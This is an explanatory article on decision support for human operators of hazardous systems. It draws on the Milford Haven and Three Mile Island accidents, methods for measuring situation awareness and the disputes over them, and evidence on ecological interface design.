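# Operator decision support in safety-critical systems: presenting system state, risk and uncertainty

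## What operators do and what decision support adds

Operator decision support means the displays, alarms, predictions and recommendations that inform a person running a hazardous system and leave the decision with that person. This person, the operator, may be a pilot, an air traffic controller, a nurse watching a bedside monitor, or someone at a refinery control desk or in a grid control centre. Many operators have little direct contact with what they are responsible for. At a refinery, for example, nobody can look inside a working distillation column. A sensor measures the liquid level, a computer displays the reading, and the operator changes the level by typing a new target into the same computer. If the reading is wrong, or is on a page of the display that nobody has open, the operator may have no quick way of finding out.

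Research on this problem belongs to human factors, the study of how well equipment fits the people who use it. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, divides the field's history into waves. After the Second World War, researchers studied which dials people could read and which levers they could reach. Later they used equations to model the person and the machine as a single control loop. Then computers took over the moment-to-moment control, and the person's job changed. The workshop's nine experts acknowledged that little was known about the new job and called themselves "neophytes" at designing for it.

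### Supervisory control

An automatic controller works in a loop. It reads a measurement, such as the level in a tank, compares it with a target called the set point, moves a valve to shrink the difference, and reads again. A refinery runs hundreds of these loops at once. The operator chooses the set points, watches the results and steps in when something goes wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control. In Sheridan and Hennessy's strict sense of the term, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the loop with the physical process. The name comes from an analogy with a supervisor who gives staff general instructions and receives summaries from them.

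They described the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. The steps happen on different timescales. An operator who is monitoring may adjust a set point every few minutes, whereas a lesson from one bad start-up may not change the plan until the next start-up. Sheridan, in *Automation*, gave a slightly different list, in which diagnosing a problem is a separate step between monitoring and intervening. This addition is sensible because an operator who cannot tell what has gone wrong has little basis for choosing a response.

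In the 1984 report's example of a nuclear plant, an extreme abnormality triggers the emergency systems electronically. The operators follow up, and they also manage less threatening failures entirely by themselves. The report explained that engineers could not specify the equations and goals for non-routine situations well enough to hand them to a computer. Operators therefore spend most of a shift overseeing a system that is working, then have to handle these situations with little warning.

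The field studies in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye* suggest that monitoring an automated plant is not easy. Researchers observed operators during normal running at two nuclear plants whose control rooms had different interfaces, and found much the same difficulties at both. Operators mostly struggled to pick out and pursue the changes that mattered against a noisy background, rather than to detect a faint abnormal sign against a quiet one. They had developed their own ways of rearranging what the control room showed them so that important signals stood out and meaningless ones didn't.

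In a layered control system, it is efficient for the lower layers not to pass their details up to the supervisor while everything works. Sheridan and Hennessy warned that when something fails, this separation can make it very difficult for the supervisor to work out what condition the system is in. They said a well-designed system would give all the information a particular decision needs and no more, put it in the most understandable form, alert the supervisor to conditions that may need attention, and suggest courses of action or at least lay out their likely results. This is still a good specification for decision support. The hardest part to meet is giving no more information than a decision needs, because the designer has to foresee the decision.

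### Where a machine can help

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the usual way of classifying the help machines give operators. It distinguishes four stages at which a machine can do part of the work: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action.

Suppose liquid is flowing into a vessel at 3 cubic metres a minute, the outlet is blocked, and 60 cubic metres of space remain. Instruments that measure and display the level and flows help the operator gather information. Software that subtracts outflow from inflow and reports that the vessel will be full in 20 minutes analyses that information. If the software advises the operator to cut the feed, it chooses an action, but only as a proposal. If it shuts the feed valve itself, it also carries out the action.

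The degree of automation can differ from stage to stage. For example, a plant may have excellent sensors but give its operators no advice. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed the scheme as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They reasoned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A later section covers experiments on what happens to operators as machines do more of the work.

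Decision support helps an operator gather information, analyse it and choose an action, but it does not carry out the action. Its recommendations have no effect on the plant unless the operator accepts them, whereas an automatic shutdown goes ahead even if the operator does nothing. A system that announces an action and performs it unless someone objects within ten seconds is therefore automation, even though the operator can veto it. Even when a system only recommends, an operator who has neither the time nor the information to check the recommendation makes the decision only in a formal sense.

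The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI applications into levels. Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021) reported that the agency based its classification of the lowest level on the four-stage model. At Level 1 the AI assists a human, and at Level 2 the two cooperate or collaborate. Level 3 is "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. EASA has begun to address Level 3 in a proposed new issue of its guidance.

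It is better to apply the distinction to tasks than to whole machines, as an example in EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* shows. A pilot and an AI-based system fly a descent together. The system manages speed, while the pilot manages attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. The pilot still does much of the flying, but the system has taken over speed control.

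### The Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994 an explosion wrecked part of the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated. The case has been a standard reference on control rooms ever since, because it involves many of the problems that can arise between a plant and the people supervising it.

That morning, a severe electrical storm disturbed several units at once. Lightning started a fire at the crude distillation unit, which supplied the rest of the complex, and staff shut that unit down. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by the end of the morning they had also shut down every unit of the neighbouring Pembroke Cracking Company plant except the fluidised catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. They tried to keep the cracker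 running. The explosion came about five hours after the trouble began.

The cracker's debutaniser is a vessel that separates butane and lighter material from petrol. Its liquid outlet valve had failed shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept pushing liquid in. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure-relief system, which led to the flare, the tall burner where a refinery disposes of unwanted gas.

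A knock-out drum upstream of the flare was meant to catch liquid so that only gas travelled on. *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture* (Marsh, 2020) attributes the drum's failure to cope to a change made years earlier. The plant had replaced an automatic pump, which sent liquid to storage at a high rate, with a slow recycle back into the process. It did this to save hydrocarbons and reprocessing costs, and had not assessed how the change might affect an emergency. Liquid overfilled the drum and surged into an outlet pipe built for gas. Corrosion had thinned the pipe, and an elbow 75 centimetres across broke. About 20 tonnes of flammable liquid and vapour escaped, drifted and ignited 110 metres away.

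Twenty-six people were injured but nobody died, largely because few people were on site on a Sunday afternoon. The explosion had disabled the flare, so the safest course was to let the fires burn, and they went out on Tuesday evening. The refinery stayed shut for nine weeks and needed nine more to regain full capacity. Marsh puts the cost at $154 million.

The operators had been dealing with this upset for hours and trying to restart a gas compressor. They had not realised that the debutaniser was filling with its outlet shut, in large part because their screens showed the valve's position incorrectly. This can happen when a screen shows the position the computer has ordered rather than the actual one, or when the position sensor has failed. In both cases the symbol on the screen looks the same as it does when the indication is correct.

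Other evidence could have exposed the error if a display had brought it together. The contents of a vessel grow at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow, which engineers call a mass balance. A screen showing the flow into the debutaniser beside the flow out of it would have contradicted the valve symbol, provided the flow readings were sound. No display in the control room showed the mass balance. The operators saw the plant one page of graphics at a time, and HSE listed the lack of process overviews among the technical failures.

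An alarm should signal an abnormal condition that requires a timely response. The Milford Haven system fell far short of this, according to HSE's full investigation report, published in 1997. The plant had about 2,040 configured alarms, and 87% of those in the main control system were high priority, so the label did little to help operators tell which alarms were most urgent. In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. That is about 26 times the rate of ten in ten minutes that the industry commonly treats as the start of an alarm flood.

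A high-level alarm for the flare knock-out drum sounded about 25 minutes before the explosion, and the investigators found no evidence that anyone saw it.

The drum alarm came roughly a quarter of an hour before the burst of 275 alarms began, so the burst cannot have hidden it from the two operators, though people often tell the story that way. A longer history of too many alarms, almost all of them marked urgent, is a better explanation. Marsh describes a cascade of alarms during the attempts to restart the compressor.

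We also cannot know what the operators would have done if they had noticed. Twenty-five minutes was probably long enough to stop the feed, but they would also have had to accept that the unit should be shut down, and HSE counts the effort to keep it running as a separate failure. Better screens would have given the two operators a fair chance of stopping the pumps, which is about as much as decision support can offer. The screens would not have freed the valve or thickened the pipe.

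Operators were still being overloaded with alarms in 2022. In September of that year two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, died in a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, after an upset that, as in 1994, spread from unit to unit and overfilled a series of vessels. Naphtha, a flammable liquid, flowed into a drum meant for fuel gas, and the brothers released it onto the ground while trying to drain the drum. The US Chemical Safety Board's final report, *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), records 3,712 alarms in just under twelve hours, an average of about 52 every ten minutes. The Board thought that less overloaded operators "might have" identified the overflow and stopped it. It was more certain that the plant's design relied too heavily on people stepping in to prevent an overflow.

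### What an operator needs to know

The Milford Haven accident suggests that an operator has to find out four things when something goes wrong, and most research on decision support concerns one of them.

Operators have to work out what state the system is in. That afternoon, the debutaniser was filling and could not empty. Even if every reading on the screens but one had been correct, the operators would still have had to reach that conclusion themselves. Researchers call this understanding of events, including a sense of what comes next, situation awareness.

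Operators need to work out what could happen and how soon. The danger from the full debutaniser was several steps downstream, in a pipe not designed to carry liquid, and there was limited time to prevent it. The time a vessel takes to fill is easy to calculate, as the 20-minute example above shows, but an operator who is acknowledging alarms every few seconds is unlikely to stop and do it.

The control system displayed the valve's position without indicating whether the reading was confirmed or doubtful. Sheridan and Hennessy had pointed out a decade earlier that operators must judge both how well a system performs and how far to believe the information it gives about its own state. They also noted that operators act on the trustworthiness they perceive, which may differ from the system's actual trustworthiness. Too little trust is also a problem, because an operator who doubts every indication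 will spend the emergency checking low-level functions that are working perfectly.

The safe response at Milford Haven was to shut the cracker down, but nothing in the control room presented that option to the operators. Marsh recommends working out such responses in advance by prioritising the safety-critical alarms and documenting the response to each. This works for emergencies that someone has anticipated. In other emergencies, the operator has to work out what to do from the state of the plant, and a software recommendation is only as reliable as the readings it uses. Software advising the Milford Haven operators using that valve signal would have based its advice on the false premise that the debutaniser was draining.

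## Situation awareness and how it is measured

Most research on situation awareness, or how well operators understand what is going on, uses a model that Mica Endsley published in 1995. The model divides situation awareness into three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant elements of a situation, comprehension is understanding what they mean, and projection is anticipating what they will do in the near future.

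For example, a vessel that holds 100 cubic metres is 62% full, and its high-level alarm is set at 92%. Liquid enters at 3.0 cubic metres a minute and leaves at 1.8. An operator who has read the level and both flows from the display has perceived the situation. To comprehend it, the operator has to recognise that the two flows should match, that the vessel is filling because they do not, and that something is probably restricting the outlet. Projection means calculating that the vessel gains 1.2 cubic metres a minute and has room for 30 more before the alarm, so it will reach the alarm level in 25 minutes if the flows stay the same.

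Mistakes at one level carry over to the next. If the operator misreads the outflow as 2.4 cubic metres a minute, the vessel seems to be gaining only 0.6 and the alarm to be 50 minutes away. An operator can also read both flows correctly and never compare them. A clearer flow reading would help with the misreading, but the missing comparison needs a different remedy, such as a display that puts the two flows side by side.

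Thinking is less orderly than the three levels suggest. Expectations guide where people look, so an operator who is sure the outlet is open may never check the outflow. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies, describes a rival model called the perceptual cycle, in which expectations guide what people look for and change in response to what they find. However, all 14 reviews referred to Endsley's definition, and the most widely tested measures follow it.

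### Freezing the simulation

Endsley's measure is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Researchers analyse the operator's goals to establish what the operator needs to know, then write questions from that analysis. The operator then runs a simulated plant. At a random moment the simulation freezes, the screens go blank, and the operator answers 10 to 15 questions from memory before the run continues. The researchers compare the answers with the state of the simulated plant when it froze. Under the recommended procedure, no freeze comes in the first three minutes, freezes are three to six minutes apart, and each lasts two minutes at most.

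This example shows possible results from a shorter set of questions about the vessel. The researchers chose the acceptable range for each answer in advance.

| Question | Level | True answer | Accepted | Operator's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How full is the vessel? | Perception | 62% | 57–67% | 65% | Right |
| What is the inflow (m³/min)? | Perception | 3.0 | 2.8–3.2 | 3.0 | Right |
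| What is the outflow (m³/min)? | Perception | 1.8 | 1.6–2.0 | 2.4 | Wrong |
| Is the vessel filling, emptying or steady? | Comprehension | Filling | Exact | Filling | Right |
| What is the likely cause? | Comprehension | Restricted outlet | Exact | Feed set too high | Wrong |
| How long until the high-level alarm? | Projection | 25 min | 20–30 min | 45 min | Wrong |
| Which alarm will come next? | Projection | High level | Exact | High level | Right |

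The operator scores two out of three for perception, one out of two for comprehension and one out of two for projection. The total is four out of seven, or 57%, but the recommended procedure keeps the levels separate because a total does not show what went wrong. The trouble here probably began with the outflow, since 45 minutes is the correct answer for someone who believes the vessel is 65% full and gaining 0.6 cubic metres a minute. This operator needs a better view of the outflow rather than training in arithmetic.

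The scoring is objective only after someone has chosen the questions and the ranges. If the researchers had not asked about the outflow, they would have had no evidence of why the projection was wrong.

SAGAT also penalises operators who look values up instead of memorising them, because the screens are blank when it asks its questions. Operators who know exactly which page shows the outflow have little reason to memorise it, but they get the question wrong. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory. This suggests that SAGAT does not penalise people with poor memories, but it does not show that remembering a value is the same as being able to find it.

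The questions may also change what they are meant to measure. Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued in the 1990s that a question can itself remind people of something or make them realize that it matters. None of the 11 studies in Endsley's review that checked for side effects found that freezes harmed performance or increased workload. But an operator who has just had to guess the outflow has a good reason to watch it before the next freeze, and performance scores may not reveal this shift in attention. SAGAT is also of little use outside a simulator, because operators can't freeze a working refinery to answer questions.

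### Questions during the task and ratings after it

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the displays visible. The operator receives a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when ready. The researcher then asks, for example, whether the vessel will reach its alarm threshold within half an hour, and records the answer and how long it took. An operator who already knows the answer, or knows where to look, should respond faster than one who has to search. Response time therefore reflects knowledge of where to find information, which SAGAT does not measure.

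Answering SPAM's questions adds to the operator's work. Six of the 15 studies that looked for side effects found that SPAM worsened performance or increased workload. Operators can also delay answering until they are less busy, so the method tends to miss the busiest minutes, which are often the ones that matter most to researchers.

Self-ratings are much easier to collect. In the short form of the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate three things from 1 to 7 after a run: the demands on their attention (D), the attention they had available (S) and their understanding (U). The score is U − (D − S). The operator in the table, who thinks there are 45 minutes to spare, might rate demand 3, available attention 5 and understanding 6, for a score of 8. A colleague who knows that only 25 minutes remain might be more worried and rate them 6, 5 and 5, for a score of 4, which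 is half the score of the operator who knows less.

According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, most studies that compared SART with question-based measures found no significant correlation. In one experiment with QUASA, in which people answer factual questions and rate their confidence in each answer, SART scores rose with confidence and fell with accuracy. People also tend to rate their awareness more favourably after doing well, regardless of what they knew. SART is therefore better evidence of how operators felt about a display than of what they learned from it.

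The Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory, or SACRI, adapts the freeze method to nuclear plants. Reactor operators follow many slowly changing variables, and the direction of change often matters more than the exact value. In SACRI, operators report whether a pressure or temperature has risen, fallen or stayed the same compared with the recent past, how it compares with normal, and where it is heading. The scoring uses signal detection theory to separate the ability to detect a change from a general readiness to report one. If four variables out of ten have drifted and an operator reports that all ten have, the operator has caught every real drift but also reported six false ones, and scores no better than someone guessing. A later section covers a nuclear automation study whose awareness measure is in dispute.

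In medicine, trained observers often rate awareness from behaviour. They agree less about awareness than about skills such as communication, probably because a nurse who understands a monitor can appear identical to one who is merely looking at it.

### How well the scores predict performance

Endsley pooled 243 studies to find out whether the question-based measures work. One test was sensitivity, meaning whether scores change when researchers alter something that should affect awareness, such as the display or the operators' experience. SAGAT detected the expected difference in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that followed the recommended procedure. SPAM detected it in 64% of studies, and SACRI in 75%, but there were only four SACRI studies.

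In these figures, a measure counts as successful when its results match what the researchers expected. But sometimes the new display is no better than the old one, and a good measure should then show no improvement.

The other test was whether people with higher awareness scores perform better, and Endsley's method for this drew strong criticism. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) noted that a paper received full marks if at least one correlation between awareness and performance was statistically significant, no matter how many others it reported. They showed that this is easy to achieve. The typical paper tested three correlations on 24 people. If the true correlation is 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, a single test has a 41% chance of reaching significance.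 With three tests, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79%.

Endsley also averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so, reasoning that not all awareness is relevant to all performance. This has some merit, since knowing the level in a vessel will not make anyone better at radio calls, but researchers need to decide which pairs are relevant before they see the results. When Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of the papers and included all 241 correlations, the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 of the papers omitted details of another 139 results, mostly for not being significant. The sensitivity figures rest on a similar at-least-one rule, so the 94% for SAGAT also warrants some caution, although Bakdash and colleagues did not reanalyse it.

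Bakdash (2021) then led a full systematic review of 678 correlations from 77 papers. The average correlation between measured awareness and performance was 0.26. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, so differences in measured awareness accounted for about 7% of the differences in performance. Individual results varied widely, with a plausible range from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, described the link between awareness and task performance as moderate and positive.

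Awareness may matter more to performance than a weak correlation indicates, because unreliable measures lower the observed correlation. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. With illustrative reliabilities of 0.5 for an awareness test and 0.8 for a performance test, a true correlation of 0.41 would appear as 0.26. One study of SAGAT with nursing students reported reliabilities from 0.37 to 0.72. The relationship may also be curved, as Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) reported in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, and an ordinary correlation can understate a curved relationship.

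None of this is much help to someone choosing a display. Even if awareness matters a great deal, a higher score on a test that measures it poorly is weak evidence that operators will catch a fault sooner. An evaluation that reports only awareness scores leaves out how quickly operators catch faults, which is the result a plant most needs. It is better to measure both, and to use the answers to individual awareness questions to work out why one display did better than another.

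### The charge of circularity

Some critics object to the concept of situation awareness itself. *Human factors and folk models* (Dekker and Hollnagel, 2004) argues that human factors relies on everyday notions presented as science. According to the paper, these folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, they resist falsification, and people apply them to situations they were never meant for. Its main example is complacency about automation, but the argument also applies to situation awareness.

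Suppose an accident investigator says that the Milford Haven operators failed to shut down the cracker because they had lost situation awareness. The explanation is circular, because the evidence that they had lost it is that they failed to shut down the cracker. It adds nothing to the facts, and it can draw attention away from the false valve indication and the missing mass balance. Dekker later warned that investigators were blaming people after the event for "losing" awareness.

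In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to critics who had dismissed their four-stage model of automation as "abracadabra", so they had a personal stake in the dispute. They argued that a large body of experiments supports the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They also argued that situation awareness is distinct from performance, that researchers can measure it through behaviour, physiology and ratings, and that claims about it can be shown to be false.

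Situation awareness is not a circular explanation of performance, at least in experiments. A SAGAT score comes from answers that operators give before anyone knows how the run will end, so it can fail to predict the outcome, and sometimes does. The modest average correlation between scores and performance is evidence against circularity, because a circular measure would have produced a strong one. But researchers can reintroduce the circularity in their analysis if they treat an awareness measure as relevant only where it predicts performance, since that guarantees the relationship they are testing.

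The reply is much less convincing for accident reports. At Milford Haven, nobody stopped the operators mid-task to ask what they knew about the debutaniser. An investigator can still report specific facts, such as that the screens showed the outlet valve as open, and these are more useful than a verdict on anyone's awareness. Dekker and Hollnagel similarly recommended that the field as a whole study the characteristics of what people do and rely less on uncertain inferences about their states of mind.

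### Awareness across people and equipment

Members of a refinery or cockpit crew do not all need to know the same things. In *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, Stanton and several co-authors proposed that researchers should treat awareness as a property of the whole system, including people, instruments, displays and procedures, instead of an individual. On this view, the useful question is whether the right information reaches the right place at the right time.

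At Milford Haven, no single display showed the flows both into and out of the debutaniser. A SAGAT test would have shown that the operators didn't know the vessel was filling, and an analysis of the system would have identified where that information stopped being passed on.

*Broken components versus broken systems* used this approach to answer Dekker's complaint about blame. It argued that Dekker had assumed one version of situation awareness, in which an individual loses it, and that anyone starting from that version would end up doubting the whole concept. According to its subtitle, "it is systems not people that lose situation awareness".

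Treating awareness as a property of the whole system avoids blaming the operator but makes awareness harder to measure. Researchers have drawn networks of the pieces of knowledge a team and its equipment hold and the links between them. *Measuring Situation Awareness* found that although many articles on cybersecurity teams stressed the importance of system-wide awareness, few described a way to measure it, and most of those modelled it instead. A network diagram can help a designer find a missing link, but it does not yet give a plant manager a score for comparing two control rooms. Without scores, there is little to check against performance, whereas measures of individual awareness can at least be checked in this way.

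In practice, a vessel can overflow even when a database somewhere in the system records that it is filling, if nobody with the authority to close the valve finds out.

### Estimating awareness from gaze

An eye tracker can follow an operator's attention continuously without the operator having to answer questions, which makes it attractive for use during real work. It most directly records where someone is looking, so it provides evidence mainly about perception. But the operator in the table might have looked straight at the outflow reading and still taken it to be 2.4.

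Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, reviewed how well physiological signals match direct measures of situation awareness. They found positive correlations for how often and how long people look at things, but not for blinking or pupil size. Of ten studies that used SAGAT or a variant, four found a significant correlation with at least one eye-tracking measure. This is not strong evidence, because a study that tests several measures is more likely to find a correlation by chance. Workload, emotion and the task also affect eye movements.

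In *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026), 25 people, mostly military students, commanded a simulated mission to protect a convoy with three drones. An eye tracker recorded in real time where they looked on the main map display. If something critical happened, such as the loss of a drone, and the participant did not look at the relevant area within three seconds, the software displayed a message, a change of colour or a blinking box. If the participant was already looking there, it displayed nothing. Each participant did one run with these alerts and one without. Twice in each run, the researchers interrupted them with another task, then returned them to the mission to make a decision.

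Participants performed significantly better with the cues, and 88% said they had not noticed them. But the control runs had no cues, so the experiment does not show how much the eye tracking contributed. Cues that appeared for every critical event might have worked just as well, though they would have added clutter. The researchers scored performance but did not test what participants knew.

In the same experiment, people who looked longer and more often at the critical areas tended to perform worse, the opposite of the usual pattern in Zhang and colleagues' review. A long look may mean careful monitoring or confusion, so software cannot treat time spent looking as a simple measure of awareness. Jei and colleagues' rule, based only on whether a person had looked at all, is easier to defend.

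Logs of which pages an operator opens and which controls they use could supply similar evidence without a camera. But a model that scores awareness from these logs has to be trained on some existing measure. If that measure is self-ratings, the model will at best predict how aware people believe they are. Logs also don't show when an operator is watching a screen closely but sees no reason to touch it.

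Eye trackers also work less reliably in changing light and need calibrating for each person. Jei and colleagues had to discard the assisted runs of two of their 25 participants because the tracker did not calibrate properly.

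## Displays that show the state of the system

Traditional control rooms give each sensor its own indicator. One dial shows a flow, another a temperature, and a lamp shows whether a valve is open. In *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) called this the single-sensor-single-indicator approach and pointed out that a computer screen of numbers can follow it as closely as a wall of dials. But operators often need to know something that no sensor measures, such as whether a reactor is losing water. They have to work it out from the readings, which may not be enough during a fault.

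Vicente and Rasmussen argued that running a power plant is difficult enough without the interface adding to the difficulty. They illustrated this with an example they admitted was exaggerated, in which a person ties a shoe by typing commands to a pair of robotic arms. The person cannot see the shoe and has only 15 meters, which give the three coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe itself. The meters show every position, but a simple task has become very hard, and noticing that a lace had snapped would be harder still.

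### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. According to the 1979 report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed.

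The valve had stuck open a year earlier, and the plant installed the light after that incident, as the President's Commission also found. The light could not detect the fault that had prompted its installation, because a stuck valve receives the same closing signal as a working one.

Other instruments showed signs of the leak. BTW Media, a technology news outlet, lists an unusually hot drain pipe, rising radiation in the containment building, a sump filling with water and falling pressure in the cooling system. No display combined these readings. The operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling system under pressure. That level was rising, so they feared that the system was overfilling and cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. But once steam had formed elsewhere in the system, the level no longer indicated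 how much water the reactor had. The Commission concluded that if the operators had left the emergency supply running, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

The rest of the control room made things worse. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off scale. The printer that logged the alarms ran more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. An operator had complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the utility had done nothing.

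The Commission also blamed training and procedures, so the light was only one of several causes. If the light had shown the valve's true position, the operators would probably have ended the accident early by closing a second valve downstream to stop the leak. But such a light would have helped only with a leak through that valve. A display comparing the water entering the reactor system with the water leaving it could have revealed a leak anywhere in the system.

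### Ecological interface design

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed a general method for designing such displays, called ecological interface design after a school of psychology that studies how people perceive their surroundings. In *Ecological Interface Design* (1992), they traced the method to work at Risø, a Danish national laboratory, where researchers had reviewed 29 serious nuclear incidents and 100 air accidents. The researchers found that the errors behind them arose when operators faced situations that designers had not anticipated or could not have anticipated. Designers usually decided what to display by listing possible events and working out what information each required, but this method cannot cover events missing from the list.

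Three Mile Island is an imperfect example for this argument, because some engineers had foreseen the accident. In 1977 a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators also interfered with the emergency water supply. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could uncover the core. Nobody passed the warning to the operators at Three Mile Island, so a display that worked without a list of known faults would still have been useful to them.

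The method is based on constraints, which are fixed relationships between variables in a working plant, such as the mass and energy balances of a vessel. A fault breaks at least one constraint. If the display shows all the variables in each constraint, an operator can see that something is wrong even when nobody anticipated the cause.

To find the constraints, designers describe the plant at several levels, which together form an abstraction hierarchy. Vicente and Rasmussen found five levels useful for process plants. For a tank that feeds another unit, they might look like this:

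| Level | What it describes | Feed tank |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Supply the next unit without overflowing |
| Abstract function | Flows of mass and energy | Inflow minus outflow equals the change in contents |
| Generalised function | Basic functions | Filling, storing, discharging |
| Physical function | Components and their connections | Pump, tank and outlet valve, with their settings and capacities |
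| Physical form | Appearance and location | A steel tank beside the pump house, with the valve at its base |

Operators can move up the hierarchy to see why something is there and down to see how it does its job. This makes fault-finding more efficient. Someone repairing a dead television can first establish that the power supply has failed, then look only at the components that serve it. Conventional displays mostly show component settings and the few variables the operator has to control. They leave out the flows of mass and energy in between, where many faults first become visible.

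Suppose the feed tank holds 100 cubic metres and contains 85. It takes in 120 cubic metres an hour and lets out 90.

Time until full = free space ÷ (inflow − outflow) = 15 ÷ (120 − 90) = 0.5 hours, or 30 minutes.

Separate gauges show an inflow of 120, an outflow of 90 and a level of 85%. All three values may be ordinary for this tank. The operator has to read all three, remember the tank's capacity, and do a subtraction and a division to find out that the tank will overflow in half an hour. A balance display draws the two flows as horizontal bars on the same scale, one above the other, with a line joining their ends. The line is vertical when the flows match. Here it leans, and it leans more the faster the tank is filling. A marker beside the level shows that the tank will be full in 30 minutes.

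The balance can also reveal a fault that nobody foresaw. After ten minutes the tank should have gained 5 cubic metres and contain 90. If the level gauge still reads 85, the measurements break the constraint. 30 cubic metres an hour are unaccounted for, and the tank may be leaking. An operator with only the level gauge would see a steady reading and might assume nothing was wrong.

The preference for displays that use shapes instead of requiring arithmetic is based partly on psychology. Vicente and Rasmussen cited an experiment by Egon Brunswik in which people estimated a size either by eye or by arithmetic. More people got the exact answer by arithmetic, but their answers varied more than ten times as much because some were very wrong. An operator estimating when a tank will fill can tolerate an error of a few minutes, but not an error by a factor of ten.

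Pilots used the artificial horizon long before ecological interface design had a name. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, suggested that the instrument is similar in spirit to the method. The display shows a pilot in cloud the aircraft's attitude, which the pilot could not otherwise see.

### What the experiments found

Vicente and Rasmussen first tested the approach on DURESS, a computer simulation of a heating process with two reservoirs. They compared an interface that showed only component settings and the variables to control with one that added the balances and other higher-level information. Novices and people with expert theoretical knowledge watched the process for 25 to 30 seconds, then recalled the final readings and diagnosed the system's state. The participants had no training in fault diagnosis and received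 no feedback, so that every fault would be new to them.

The added information improved diagnosis, mainly for the experts. People who remembered the higher-level variables accurately also tended to diagnose accurately, but memory for component settings was not significantly related to diagnosis. Memory was significantly worse in trials where the simulation broke the laws of physics, although the screen looked the same. This suggests that the information helped because it made sense, not simply because it was well drawn. But the participants watched the process without controlling it.

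*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports a much longer test, in which students ran a later version of the simulation for six months. They started it up, adjusted it, shut it down and handled routine and unusual faults. Half used an ecological interface, and half used a piping and instrumentation diagram, the standard schematic of pipes, valves and readings. The ecological group was generally faster at detecting faults and more accurate at diagnosing them. The interface made little difference to average speed in normal running. However, there were only six students, and they differed greatly.

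Borst, Visser and colleagues noted that six-month studies of this kind found gains in skill and knowledge but also reported several limitations. One was that the display did not guarantee understanding. Students who thought about what the shapes meant came to know the process well, but those who only learned to keep the shapes in line gained shallow knowledge and could perform poorly.

Professional operators are a tougher test of an interface because they already know their plant. *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control* (Jamieson, 2007) compared three interfaces on a petrochemical simulator. Operators used either their existing style of screen, an ecological interface, or an ecological interface with added information about their tasks. The clearest gains came with the added task information, which helped operators finish the scenarios faster and with fewer control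 actions. This result fits poorly with the pure form of the theory, which derives the display from the plant alone, but it suggests that designers can improve an ecological interface by adding what they know about the operator's job.

The most realistic tests took place at Halden, a Norwegian research centre with a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant. In *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control* (2008), Catherine Burns and colleagues had six licensed crews use ecological displays, traditional displays and an improved version of the traditional ones. The ecological displays improved situation awareness in scenarios that the procedures did not cover, mainly while crews were still detecting the problem. In scenarios that the procedures did cover, the advantage disappeared, and crews with ecological displays sometimes scored worse on individual measures. Nathan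 Lau and colleagues assessed task performance in the same programme and again found the advantage mainly in monitoring for unanticipated events.

This pattern is close to what the theory predicts. A crew following a good procedure already has instructions for what to check, so it has less need for a picture of the plant's mass and energy. Six crews are too few for a firm conclusion, and awareness scores are weak evidence of performance. Still, both the student studies and the Halden studies found the benefit in faults and not in routine work, as the theory predicts.

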